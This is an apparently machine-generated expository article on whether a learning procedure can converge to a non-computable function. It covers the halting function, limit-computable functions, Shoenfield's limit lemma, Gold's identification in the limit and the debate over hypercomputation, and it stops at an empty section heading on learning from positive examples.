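# Can a learning procedure converge to a non-computable function?

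## Computable functions, finite descriptions and the outputs of a learner

A learning procedure is a rule that takes in data and returns hypotheses, which it revises as more data arrive. Each hypothesis is a finite object that a person could store in a file and run. Over time, the hypotheses may converge to some function. Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which functions a computer could calculate with unlimited time and memory. Whether the function a learner converges to must be one of these depends on what "converge" means, and mathematicians have defined it in several ways.

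### A table filled in entry by entry

Suppose that an unknown function f assigns 0 or 1 to each positive integer, and that its values arrive in order. A simple learner copies each value into a table and answers 0 for every number not yet in the table. For example, let f be 1 at perfect squares and 0 elsewhere. After the first five values, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the learner's hypothesis is 1 at 1 and 4, and 0 everywhere else. This hypothesis is wrong at 9, 16 and every later square. The learner permanently corrects the mistake at 9 when the ninth value arrives, and the mistake at 16 when the sixteenth arrives.

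For any single input, the hypotheses may give the wrong answer at first, but from some point on they all give the right one. In that sense they converge to f, but none of them equals f, because each table contains finitely many 1s and there are infinitely many squares.

The limit function here is easy to compute, since a few lines of code can test whether a number is a square. But the learner's rule does not depend on that. It would copy down the values of any f, and a limit of finite tables can be a function that no program computes.

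### Programs and computable functions

A function is computable if a single program halts with the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it needs. Nearly everything below depends on the requirement that the same program work for all inputs.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made the idea of a program exact. His machine has finitely many internal states and a tape divided into squares that each hold at most one symbol. The current state and the scanned symbol determine the next step, in which the machine writes or erases a symbol, or moves one square along the tape, and then enters the next state. A finite list of rules for these steps specifies the machine completely. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes each rule as four items (state, symbol, action, next state) and lets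 the machine halt when no rule applies.

Other models of computation, including Python, Conway's Game of Life and Minecraft, compute exactly the same functions. So *Gödel for Goldilocks* (2014) can define a computable function as one that a finite Python program computes on a laptop. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that every reasonable notion of mechanical calculation leads to this same class of functions. Nobody can prove it, because "reasonable" has no formal definition, but no proposed model has contradicted it.

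A program that runs forever on some inputs computes only a partial function, which is undefined on those inputs. Bédard calls partial functions computable too, while Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, reserve the word for functions defined on every input, as the definition above does.

Since a program is a finite text, one can list all programs, shorter ones first and those of equal length alphabetically, and number them. A program's number is its index. Turing numbered his machines by translating their rules into digits, and his machine that prints 010101... without end has a 47-digit number. He noted that adding an irrelevant rule to a machine changes its number but not its output, so every computable function has infinitely many indices. A universal computer takes an index i and an input x and runs program i on x.

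### The halting function

The halting function takes the index of a program that needs no input, and gives 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Every program does one or the other, so the function has a value for every index, but no program computes it.

To see why, suppose that some program H did. For each number i, let D(i) be the program with no input whose only instruction is "run program i on input i". A computer can produce the text of D(i) from i, so we can build a program Q that takes a number i, applies H to D(i), and then does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H gives 1 and stopping if H gives 0. Q is a program, so it has an index q. Running Q on input q is the same computation as running D(q). If H gives 1 for D(q), then Q loops, so D(q) never stops and H is wrong. If H gives 0, then Q stops, so D(q) stops and H is wrong again. So H does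 not exist.

Strachey (1965) published a version of this argument, a few lines long, in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Turing had explained a proof to him in 1953, but Strachey promptly forgot it. Turing's 1936 theorem was about a related problem, whether a machine will go on printing digits forever.

The theorem rules out a single program that correctly determines, for every program, whether it stops. For many individual programs, the answer is still obvious. If a program stops, running it for long enough will show this, but as Bédard points out, no amount of waiting can show that a program never stops.

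### More functions than programs

The halting function might look like a freak, but counting shows that almost all functions are non-computable. Programs form a list, so the computable functions form a list too. The functions that assign 0 or 1 to each positive integer do not. Take any list of them; it might begin like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: always 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
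| f₂: always 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| f₃: 1 on odd numbers | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| f₄: 1 on squares | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

Flipping each entry on the diagonal gives 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. The resulting function g, with g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n), differs from every fₙ at n, so the list omits g. The same construction gives a missing function for any other list. A collection is countable if some list contains all its members. The computable functions are countable, but the collection of all functions is not. The non-computable functions are also uncountable, since alternating between a list of them and a list of the computable ones would produce a list of all functions.

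The computable functions can be listed, but no program can generate the list. If one could, the diagonal function g would be computable by finding the nth function's program, running it on n, and flipping the answer. Then g would be on the list, which is impossible because it differs from every function there. As Turing explained, the step that fails is finding the nth function's program, because it requires separating the programs that halt on every input from those that don't, and no program can do this.

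### Finite domains and lookup tables

On a finite domain, by contrast, every function is computable, because a program can store the answer for each input and look it up. For example, there are 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) pictures made of 8 by 8 black or white squares, and any labelling of them, however arbitrary, can be computed by a program. The program may be extremely long, but the definition of computability sets no limit on length.

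Even the halting function becomes computable when restricted to the first thousand programs. One of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible thousand-bit tables gives the correct values, and there is a program that contains it. Finding out which table is correct may be very hard, but computability requires only that the program exist. A function on an infinite domain can also be computable even though no one knows which program computes it. Let r(n) be 1 if the decimal expansion of π contains n fives in a row, and 0 otherwise. Either runs of every length occur, and r is always 1, or there is a longest run of some length k, and r is 1 up to k and 0 afterwards. Each of these possible functions has a program, so r is computable whichever one it is.

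No single program can return the correct halting table for every size. If a program took a number N and returned the correct table for the first N programs, we could find out whether program i halts by reading the last entry of the table of size i. That would compute the halting function, which is impossible. Turing similarly observed that perhaps any given number of figures of a non-computable sequence he had defined can be calculated, "but not by a uniform process".

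A learner on a finite domain therefore cannot converge to a non-computable function, because no such function exists on that domain. The question arises only when there are infinitely many inputs.

### Description length and oracles

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed universal computer. For a function, it is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Bédard credits the idea to Solomonoff (1964), Kolmogorov (1965) and Chaitin (1966), who reached it independently through the study of induction, information and randomness respectively. Switching to another universal computer changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two.

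A string of a million 1s has a very short description, but most strings of a million bits do not. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

Description length is a property of the function, not of the text that a learner returns. After a million values of the squares function, the table learner returns a table with a million entries, but the function in that table has a short description, since it is 1 at the squares up to a million and 0 elsewhere. If the values came from coin tosses, the function would almost certainly have no such short description, and the description length of the hypotheses would grow by roughly one bit per toss.

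A non-computable function has no program, so it has no finite description length. It may still have a short definition. For example, one sentence of English can define the halting function without giving a way to compute its values.

To reason about such functions, logicians use an imaginary device. *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (Turing, 1938) describes a machine that follows an ordinary table of rules except in one special internal state. In that state, an outside source answers a question that the machine has written on its tape, and the answer determines the next state. Turing called this source "a kind of oracle" and said only that it "cannot be a machine". His oracle answered a wide class of questions about whole numbers. With a weaker oracle that answers only whether a given program halts, a machine can compute the halting function simply by consulting the oracle. Turing showed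 that the diagonal argument still applies to machines with his oracle, so none of them can decide which machines with the same oracle go on printing digits forever.

### Learners and their outputs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Formal Learning Theory* defines a learner as a function that assigns a hypothesis to each finite sequence of observations. The definition does not require an algorithm, so a rule that consults a halting oracle before each hypothesis is still a learner, though not a computable one, because no algorithm can carry it out. Whether a learner is computable is a separate question from whether the function it approaches is computable.

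When the hypotheses are programs, each is a text that computes a function, and Papazov and Flammarion distinguish the text from the function. One program may test whether a number is a square by taking its root, and another by multiplying out 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and so on. A learner that switches between them changes its text but not its answers. One cannot always tell when this has happened. Bédard proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it computes even a function as simple as n + 1.

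A learner's "output" can mean three things. The plainest is its hypothesis at a given stage, such as what it returns after five values or after a million. This hypothesis always exists, and it is always a finite object if the learner represents its hypotheses as programs or tables.

The word can also mean the hypothesis the learner finally settles on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a learner converges to a hypothesis by time n if it returns that hypothesis at n and at every later time. In its example, a rule for predicting the colour of emeralds returns "all emeralds are green" as long as every observed emerald is green. If the emeralds are always green, the rule has converged from the first observation. If the third emerald and all later ones are blue, the rule switches at the third to "green before the third, blue from then on" and keeps that hypothesis. The first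 two emeralds are green in both cases, so after seeing only those, one cannot tell whether the rule has already converged.

A learner may never settle on one hypothesis. The table learner, given the squares, changes its table at 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on without end. Another learner returns the first function in the list f₁ to f₄ above that fits the data so far. On the same values, it returns "always 1" after one value, "1 on odd numbers" after two, and "1 on squares" from the third value onwards.

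In the remaining sense, the output is the limit function. If the answers that successive hypotheses give at an input x eventually stop changing, the value they settle on is the value of the limit function at x. Mathematicians call this pointwise convergence, and the stage at which the answers stop changing may differ from one input to the next. The table learner needs nine values to give the right answer at 9 and a million values to give the right answer at a million. Its limit function is the squares function, as it is for the learner with the list, but the table learner never returns that function.

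In the paper that defined computability, Turing wrote about real numbers whose digits a machine can print. He remarked that the limit of a sequence of computable numbers is guaranteed to be computable only if some rule defines the sequence. But the limit can be non-computable even when there is a rule, and a program that guesses and later corrects its guesses is enough to produce such a sequence.

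## Guessing and correcting: functions computable in the limit

Suppose a program takes two numbers, an input x and a stage s, and always halts with a guess g(x, s) at the value of some function f at x. If, for every x, the guesses g(x, 1), g(x, 2), g(x, 3) and so on eventually stop changing and settle on f(x), then f is limit-computable. This definition suits functions whose values are whole numbers. Guesses at a real number can keep changing by ever smaller amounts, so convergence needs a different definition there.

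The definition requires one program for all the stages. If each stage could have its own program, every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each positive integer would qualify, because it is the pointwise limit of finite tables and each table has a program. Requiring a single program excludes most of these functions. The possible programs for g can be put in a list, so the limit-computable functions can be too, but no list contains every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each positive integer. The table learner can converge to any of these functions only because it is given their values, while the program for g is given only x and s.

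### The halting function as a limit

The halting function is limit-computable. The guess g(i, s) is found by running program i for s steps, and is 1 if the program has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. If program A stops after 3 steps, B after 12 and C after 200, their guesses change from 0 to 1 at those steps. If D and E run forever, their guesses stay at 0.

| Program | Stage 1 | Stage 10 | Stage 100 | Stage 1,000 | Halting function |
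|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stops after 3 steps) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (stops after 12 steps) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (stops after 200 steps) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D (never stops) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (never stops) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guess about any one program changes at most once, from 0 to 1, and the value it settles on is always right. So one program can generate a sequence of computable functions whose pointwise limit is not computable. At stage 100, however, the guesses about C, D and E are the same, so we cannot tell from them that the guess about C will change.

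By stage 1,000 all five guesses are correct, but over the whole list of programs infinitely many guesses are wrong at every stage. If only finitely many were wrong at stage s, we could store the right answers for those programs in a table and use g(i, s) for all the others. That would compute the halting function, which is impossible.

*Computing in the Limit* (van der Mude, 2013) lists description length among several other examples. The first guess for a string x is the length of a program that contains x and prints it. At stage s, the procedure runs every shorter program for s steps and, if any of them print x and stop, lowers the guess to the length of the shortest one that does. The guess never rises and cannot fall below zero, so it changes only finitely many times and settles on the length of the shortest program that prints x.

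Yet no program computes description lengths. Suppose that a program of 10,000 bits did. A slightly longer program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first with a description length of more than a million bits. That program would then be a description of the string only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

### Shoenfield's limit lemma

Shoenfield (1959) proved in *On Degrees of Unsolvability* that the functions computable by such guessing, called limit-computable functions, are exactly those that a machine with a halting oracle can compute. Both directions of this result, known as the limit lemma, have short proofs.

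Suppose first that a program g generates guesses that converge to f. A machine with a halting oracle can then compute f(x). Starting with s = 1, it writes a program that searches the later stages for a guess g(x, t) different from g(x, s) and halts if it finds one. It then uses the oracle to check whether this program halts. If the program halts, the guess at stage s is not final, and the machine repeats the procedure with the next s. If the program doesn't halt, the guess never changes again, so the machine returns g(x, s). Since the guesses converge, the machine eventually reaches such a stage.

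For the other half, suppose that a machine M computes f with a halting oracle. A program without the oracle can compute the guess g(x, s) by simulating M on input x for s steps. Whenever M queries the oracle about whether some program halts, the simulation runs that program for s steps and answers yes if it has halted by then and no otherwise. If the simulation of M finishes, g(x, s) is its result. Otherwise, g(x, s) is 0.

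Some of these substitute answers may be wrong and may cause errors in the simulation. But when M runs on x with the real oracle, it stops after finitely many steps, so it makes only finitely many queries. There is therefore a stage by which every queried program that ever halts has halted. From then on, the substitute answers to these queries are all correct. Once s is also at least the number of steps that M takes, the simulation returns f(x) at every later stage.

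For example, let M take a finite list of programs and return 1 if an odd number of them halt, and 0 otherwise. When the list A, B, C, D, E is simulated, none have halted by stage 1, one has by stage 10, two have by stage 100 and three have by stage 1,000. The guesses at these stages are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the last is correct.

### Programs that halt on every input

Some functions cannot be computed in the limit. One gives 1 for a program that halts on every input and 0 for a program that runs forever on at least one input.

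A natural attempt is to output, at stage s, the smallest input up to s on which the program has not stopped within s steps, or s itself if there is none. If the program runs forever on some input, the output eventually settles on the smallest such input. But if the program halts on every input, the output keeps growing and never settles. Van der Mude describes a similar procedure, which also fails to converge for programs that always halt.

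No other method works either, and the proof resembles the one for the halting function. Suppose guesses g(i, s) settled on 1 for every program i that halts on all inputs, and on 0 for every other program. For each number i, let E(i) be the program that runs program i on the pair (i, n) when given n. Let Q be the program that takes a pair (i, n), checks stages n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on, and halts at the first one where the guess about E(i) is 0. Q has an index q. Given n, E(q) runs Q on (q, n), so it looks for a stage from n onwards where the guess about E(q) itself is 0.

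If the guesses about E(q) settle on 1, there are no 0s from some stage on, so E(q) runs forever on every large enough n and the guesses are wrong. If they settle on 0, there is a 0 after every stage, so E(q) halts on every input and the guesses are wrong again.

A halting oracle does not help with this question either, by Shoenfield's lemma. Van der Mude proves the related result that no limit procedure can list exactly the programs that halt on every input, even if it may revise each entry finitely many times.

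Two limits, however, are enough to determine whether a program halts on every input. Let h(i, n, s) be 1 if program i stops within s steps on each of the inputs from 1 to n, and 0 otherwise. For fixed n, the values settle on 1 as s grows if the program halts on the first n inputs, and stay at 0 otherwise. As n grows, these settled values are all 1 if the program halts on every input, and are 0 from some n onwards if it doesn't. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, proved that one can obtain every arithmetic function by applying finitely many limits, one after another, to a computable function of a simple kind. Arithmetic functions are those definable with addition, multiplication, logical connectives and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number".

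### Knowing how long to wait

The guesses g(x, s) about a limit-computable function f are eventually right at each input x, but the definition does not require any way of telling when. If there is a computable function m such that g(x, s) = f(x) for every s ≥ m(x), called a computable rate of convergence, then f is computable, because a program can calculate m(x) and return g(x, m(x)).

So no computable function m can be a rate of convergence for the halting guesses. In the table above, m would have to be at least 3 for A, 12 for B and 200 for C, and could be anything for D and E. In general, m would have to give a number of steps after which a program that is still running will never stop. Any computable function is too small for infinitely many programs, because we could correct finitely many errors with a table.

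The converse fails, because guesses can converge to a computable function with no computable rate of convergence. Let g(i, s) be 1 if program i stops at exactly step s, and 0 otherwise. Each program stops at most once, so the guesses about it are eventually always 0, and the limit is the computable function that is 0 everywhere. But if m were a computable rate of convergence for these guesses, a program could decide whether any program i ever stops by running it for m(i) steps, which no program can do. So the lack of a computable rate of convergence for one sequence of guesses does not show that its limit is non-computable.

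The halting guesses change at most once for every program, but this bound doesn't make their limit computable, as a computable rate of convergence would. Knowing the exact number of corrections, however, would let us compute the limit. If we learn that exactly three of the five programs in the table stop, we can run all five side by side until the third one stops, at step 200, and conclude that the other two never will.

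### Gold and Putnam in 1965

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* treated guessing with corrections as a kind of decision procedure. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses about a problem. He counted the problem as "solved in the limit" if, after some finite point, all the guesses are correct and the same. The requirement that they be the same matters only when a problem has several correct answers, as when the answer is a program, since many programs compute the same function. Gold applied the idea to learning from examples in the same paper and developed it in a better-known 1967 paper.

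In the other paper, *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965) imagined a machine that receives a number and prints a finite sequence of yeses and noes, the last of which is the correct answer. Nobody can tell from the printout whether the machine will change its answer again. Putnam called sets with such procedures decidable by "empirical" means, since someone who always trusts the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and ends up right, but is never sure of it.

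Gold and Putnam partly rediscovered Shoenfield's result. Terwijn (2002), in *Learning and Computing in the Limit*, writes that Gold was apparently unaware of it, and Putnam derived his own version from the logical form of definitions. Higuchi and Kihara (2012), in *Inside the Muchnik Degrees I*, credit Shoenfield, Gold, Putnam and Yuri Ershov.

Putnam proved that a yes-or-no question about numbers is limit-computable exactly when there are computable tests R and S such that the following holds for every number x. The answer for x is yes if and only if there is a number a such that x, a and b pass R for every number b. The answer is no if and only if there is a number a such that x, a and b pass S for every b.

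At stage s, the procedure goes through a = 0, 1, 2 and so on, testing each a with the values of b up to s. It stops at the first a that has failed exactly one of the two tests, and guesses yes if that test is S and no if it is R. Suppose the right answer is yes, and let a be the smallest number that passes R for every b. No number passes S for every b, so all the smaller numbers eventually fail both tests, while a eventually fails S and never fails R. From then on the guess is always yes. The argument for no is the same with R and S swapped.

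When we ask whether a program halts on every input, only the answer "no" can be defined in the required form. The answer is "no" if there is an input a such that, for every number of steps b, the program is still running on a after b steps. The natural definition of "yes" begins with "for every input", and the argument about E(q) shows that no rewording can give it the required form.

Putnam then asked what a machine can do if it may correct its answer at most k times, with the same k for every input. His answer involves recursively enumerable questions, for which a program can confirm every yes but perhaps not every no. Whether a given program stops is one such question. A question is decidable with at most k corrections, for some fixed k, exactly when it can be built from finitely many recursively enumerable questions with "and", "or" and "not".

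Every such combination can be rewritten as a list of n pairs, where the answer is yes exactly when at least one pair has its first part confirmed and its second part not. A guessing procedure can start with no, run all the confirming programs in parallel, and update its answer as confirmations come in. Each pair can switch on once and off once, so the answer changes at most 2n times. Conversely, suppose a procedure changes its guess about x at most k times. For each i from 0 to k, a program can confirm that the guess has changed at least i times and was yes after the ith change (for i = 0, that the first guess was yes). The final answer is yes exactly when this holds for some i and the guess does not change i + 1 times.

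A guessing procedure needs at most two corrections to find out whether exactly one of two programs stops. It starts with no, switches to yes when one program stops, and goes back to no if the other stops too. Finding out whether an odd number of programs in a list stop takes more corrections for longer lists. For any k, the device behind E(q) can be used to write k + 1 programs that refer to the list containing them and stop one after another, each as soon as the current guess is right for the number that have stopped so far. Each stop makes the guess wrong, so the procedure must make at least k + 1 corrections.

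The table below lists the cases. Terwijn presents the first three in the same way, for a learner who has to find out from a stream of observed facts whether a statement is true.

| Corrections allowed | First guess | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Withheld until certain | Is n a square? |
| One | No | Does program i stop? |
| One | Yes | Does program i run forever? |
| A fixed number | Either | Does exactly one of programs i and j stop? |
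| Finitely many, with no fixed limit | Either | Do an odd number of the programs on a list stop? |
| No number is enough | Either | Does program i halt on every input? |

In a note added in 1964, Putnam reported an unpublished theorem of the logician Hartley Rogers that the problems decidable with a fixed number of corrections are those that a machine can solve by asking a halting oracle a fixed number of questions, all at once. Shoenfield's lemma covers the case where the number of corrections is finite but has no fixed limit. The number of questions is then also finite with no fixed limit, and each question may depend on the answers to earlier ones.

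### Does reaching a limit count as computing?

Computability theorists agree about these theorems, but some authors have drawn a larger conclusion from them. The computer scientist Peter Kugel argues that computers can already do more than compute. In *It's Time to Think Outside the Computational Box* (2005), he asks how a machine could write its own programs from examples. Suppose the examples classify the numbers from 1 to 6, and the even ones are "gleeks" (Kugel's made-up word) while the odd ones are not. The obvious answer is a program that tests for even numbers, but gleeks might be only the even numbers smaller than 8. An ordinary computation has to give one answer for these six examples and stop. Whatever program it returns, infinitely many others also fit, and it can never return any of those for these examples.

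Kugel proposes counting a machine's last output as its result, even if the machine never announces that this output is the last. He uses the procedure in the halting table to prove that a computer used this way can solve problems that no computation can. His machine learns from examples as the learner with the list f₁ to f₄ does, by returning the first program on its list that fits the data so far. If the right program is on the list, and every program on the list always halts, the machine eventually returns the right one and keeps it. Kugel compares accepting the last output as a result with the step the Greeks faced over the square root of 2, which is not a number if only fractions are numbers.

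The two procedures go beyond computation in different senses. The halting guesses converge to a non-computable function. With the list, the machine settles on a program, so the function it learns is computable, as in Gold's 1967 model, but no computation can recognise from finitely many examples that the current program is the final one. Kugel acknowledges that a provisional "does not halt" is useless to someone debugging a program, and that a blind search through all programs for one that prints a greeting could take impractically long.

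He also applies the idea to people. In *You Don't Need a Hypercomputer to Evaluate an Uncomputable Function*, he says he believes that the human mind can evaluate functions no machine can compute, and that computers can too if they are allowed to revise their answers. The chapter *Early Hypercomputers* describes his model of the mind, which has four parts, each assigned to a class of problems that an ordinary program cannot decide. The chapter objects that a machine could solve the halting problem and still be unable to feel angry or fall in love. A more direct problem is that people's habit of revising their theories is weak evidence for the model, because the table learner revises its table of the squares function forever and its limit is still computable.

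The logician Martin Davis is the best-known critic of hypercomputation, the project of describing machines that compute non-computable functions. In *Why There Is No Such Discipline as Hypercomputation* (2006), he imagines engineers unveiling a machine that they guarantee will print a non-computable sequence. However long it runs, the audience sees only finitely many numbers, and any finite sequence begins infinitely many computable sequences and infinitely many non-computable ones. The output therefore cannot support the guarantee. Likewise, we could not learn from any printout that the limit of the halting guesses is non-computable, and we know it only because there is a proof.

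Davis had argued in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that the proposed machines produce non-computable output only when someone has supplied them with non-computable input. This objection does not apply to Kugel's procedure, which needs only an ordinary computer and a program to examine, because the procedure does not guarantee that any particular answer is final. Davis also objects to the name "hypercomputation". Logicians have studied non-computable functions intensively since the work of Emil Post and Stephen Kleene in the 1940s, and he thinks the newer authors have replaced "non" with "hyper" and ignored the earlier results. The history of the limit lemma fits this complaint, since Shoenfield published it long before anyone promoted the idea.

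*Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* calls Davis's judgement that a more general form of computation is "extremely doubtful" "a hard position to maintain", partly because it is so difficult to prove such a thing impossible. This disagreement is about whether nature might contain stronger machines, and nobody disputes that a laptop can run the halting guesses.

*Early Hypercomputers* goes too far in concluding that machines which guess and correct "transcend the Church–Turing limit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) states the thesis as a claim about effective computation. A Turing machine can carry out every step of the guessing, so the procedure does not refute the thesis. To compute the halting function effectively, the procedure would also have to show when each answer is final, which it does not do.

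The philosopher Kevin Kelly accepts that the answers are never certain, but denies that this makes them second-rate. In *Uncomputability*, Kelly (2003) argues that uncomputable problems resemble the scientific problems that raise David Hume's problem of induction, the question of how past observations can justify a claim about all future ones. Philosophers often respond to Hume by describing inquiry as an endless process that converges to the truth without our ever being able to tell that it has done so. Kelly recommends the same standard for uncomputable mathematical questions.

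His department's page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology*, compares two hypotheses: that a certain program will never halt, and that bread will never stop nourishing. A single event can refute either one, but no finite number of observations can verify it. We can test the first by running the program, while the second depends on the outside world. The page likens the problem of induction to eating an infinite noodle, and the halting problem to a hard sweet that fits in the mouth but never dissolves.

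Kelly also argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simple answers, helps in both domains. In the halting problem, for example, someone who starts by guessing "never halts" has to correct the guess at most once. Someone who starts with "halts" may need two corrections, because they must eventually switch to "never halts" if the program keeps running, and switch back if it then stops. The rule for predicting the colour of emeralds also starts with the simple answer.

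A review of the published version, *Uncomputability* (2004), said that the comparison does not surprise computability theorists, and quoted Kelly's acknowledgement that Putnam and Gold had pioneered the idea. Terwijn's comparison of computing with learning also shows a limit of the parallel. In Shoenfield's lemma a single program generates all the guesses, so a halting oracle can determine whether that program will ever produce a different one. A learner whose data come from outside has no such program to check. The text of program D determines everything D will ever do, and a halting oracle could establish that D never stops. The oracle could not determine whether bread will always nourish unless we already had a program that generates the course of nature.

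## Gold's identification in the limit: why the settled hypothesis is computable

Gold's 1967 paper, *Language Identification in the Limit*, assumes that some program generates the data and studies whether a learner can find one. In the version for functions, f is an unknown member of a known class of computable functions. The learner receives the values f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and returns a program after each value. By Gold's criterion, now called explanatory learning (EX), the learner succeeds on f if it changes its program finitely many times and the last program computes f on every input.

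The learner has seen only finitely many values when it makes its last change. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) remark in *Learning Recursive Functions* that some form of learning must therefore have taken place. The values can arrive in any order, as long as every input eventually appears, because the learner can wait until it has an unbroken run of values from the start. Like the guessing procedures, the learner gives no signal that it has finished. Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994) note in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines* that there may be no algorithm for telling whether and when it has converged.

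Any single computable function is learnable, because a learner can ignore the data and always return a program for that function. The difficulty is finding one learner that succeeds on every function in a class.

Behaviourally correct learning, or BC, requires every program the learner returns from some stage on to compute f, but the programs may go on changing forever. One class that BC covers consists of the functions whose values, from some input on, are all indices of programs for the function itself. (A program that returns its own index on every input computes one of these.) A learner that returns the latest value it has seen BC-learns this class. An EX learner would have to settle on one program, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function. John Case and Carl Smith proved that no computable learner EX-learns this class. Balbach (2026), in *Some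 classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions*, gives computer-checked proofs that BC covers strictly more classes than EX, and that even BC does not cover the class of all computable functions.

### Why success requires a computable target

If a learner succeeds on f under EX, the program it settles on computes f, so f is computable. If it succeeds under BC, every program it outputs after some point computes f, so f is again computable. A learner therefore cannot succeed on a non-computable function, however it finds its programs, even with an oracle.

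Pointwise convergence does not guarantee a computable limit. When the table learner receives the values of the halting function, each of its hypotheses is computable, but their pointwise limit is the halting function, which is not. The same run has no limit in Gold's sense, because every table is wrong somewhere and the learner must eventually replace it.

### Identification by enumeration

Gold's best-known method, which Kugel's machine uses, goes through a list of functions and returns the first one that fits the data. A program must generate the list, and every function on it must be defined on every input. For example, let the list be g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, where gₖ(n) is 1 if k divides n and 0 otherwise, and let the target be g₆.

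| Value received | Newly ruled out | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| f(1) = 0 | g₁ | g₂ |
| f(2) = 0 | g₂ | g₃ |
| f(3) = 0 | g₃ | g₄ |
| f(4) = 0 | g₄ | g₅ |
| f(5) = 0 | g₅ | g₆ |
| f(6) = 1 | g₇, g₈ and all later ones | g₆ |

The learner reaches the right function, g₆, after five values, when infinitely many others still fit. After the sixth value, only g₆ fits, so the learner could announce success. Not every list allows this. If we put the function that is always 0 at the front, a learner that has seen only 0s can never confirm that this is the right function, because gₖ starts with k − 1 zeros and so infinitely many gₖ still fit.

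The method works for any such list. Each function before the target on the list either equals the target or differs from it at some input. If it differs, the learner discards it for good when the value at that input arrives. Finitely many functions come before the target, so the learner changes its hypothesis finitely many times.

The learner may make many wrong predictions, though. If it uses its current hypothesis to predict the next value, it makes five on the way to g₆. Suppose instead that it knows the target is one of g₁ to g₈ and predicts whatever most of the remaining functions give. It then correctly predicts 0 five times and is wrong only at 6, where g₇ and g₈ outvote g₆. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining functions. Zeugmann and Zilles describe how Jānis Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds extended this idea to infinite lists of functions with values 0 and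 1, by voting within larger and larger blocks. The learner then makes at most about 4 log₂ n wrong predictions on the nth function, or about 80 on the millionth.

Zeugmann and Zilles also prove a converse. Suppose a learner must return a program that halts on every input, whatever data it receives. If we apply it to every finite sequence of numbers, the programs it returns form a computable list that contains every function it can learn. So under this restriction the learnable classes are exactly those that some computable list covers. Bārzdiņš and Freivalds characterised the same classes by running time. A class is learnable in this sense if and only if one computable time limit is enough to compute every function in it, with at most finitely many exceptional inputs for each function.

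Without the restriction, learners can do more. Call a function self-describing if its first value is the index of a program that computes it. A learner can EX-learn all self-describing functions by returning the first value, yet no computable list contains them all. For any computable function, we can write a program that returns its own index first and then the values of that function. So if a computable list contained every self-describing function, deleting the first value from each function on it would give a computable list of all the computable functions, which does not exist.

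### No computable learner identifies every computable function

A learner could try to apply enumeration to the list of all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. Suppose program i has given all the right values so far but is still running on the next input when the value for that input arrives. If the learner waits and program i never stops, the learner is stuck. If the learner moves on and program i is just slow, it may have abandoned a correct program. No algorithm can always tell whether a program is slow or will never stop.

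That defeats one method, but Gold proved that every computable method fails. For any given computable learner, he constructed a function on which it never settles. Let M be a computable learner. We can assume that M always returns some program, because a learner that gets stuck on some data can be modified to repeat an earlier program while it waits, as Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues explain in *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*.

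We start with the single value 0. We then extend the data with 0s only, and separately with 1s only, running M on longer and longer extensions of both kinds until it returns a program different from its current one. If M learns every computable function, this must happen, because the data followed by 0s forever and the data followed by 1s forever are two different computable functions, and M's current program can compute at most one of them. We keep the extension on which M changed its program and repeat the procedure from there.

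Continuing this construction forever defines a function f on which M changes its program infinitely often. Since M is computable, a program can carry out the whole construction, so f is a computable function on which M fails.

For instance, let M predict that the latest value will repeat forever. After 0 it returns "always 0". Adding more 0s leaves this hypothesis unchanged, but adding a 1 changes it to "0, then always 1", and adding a 0 after that changes it again. The construction produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is easy to compute.

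A variant of the proof covers BC. We extend the data with 0s until M returns a program that halts on the next input, then choose a next value that differs from the program's output. M must eventually return such a program, because otherwise it would fail on the function that continues with 0s forever. Repeating this gives a computable function for which M returns infinitely many wrong programs.

Another variant shows that two learnable classes can have an unlearnable union. One class contains the self-describing functions, and the other contains the functions that are 0 from some input on, all of which appear in a computable list. The construction now makes the first value of f its own index, and replaces the extension by 1s with a single 1 followed by 0s. If M keeps changing its program, it fails on f, which is self-describing. If at some point neither extension makes M change its program,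 it returns the same program for two different functions that both end in 0s, so it fails on at least one.

### Learning from positive examples only

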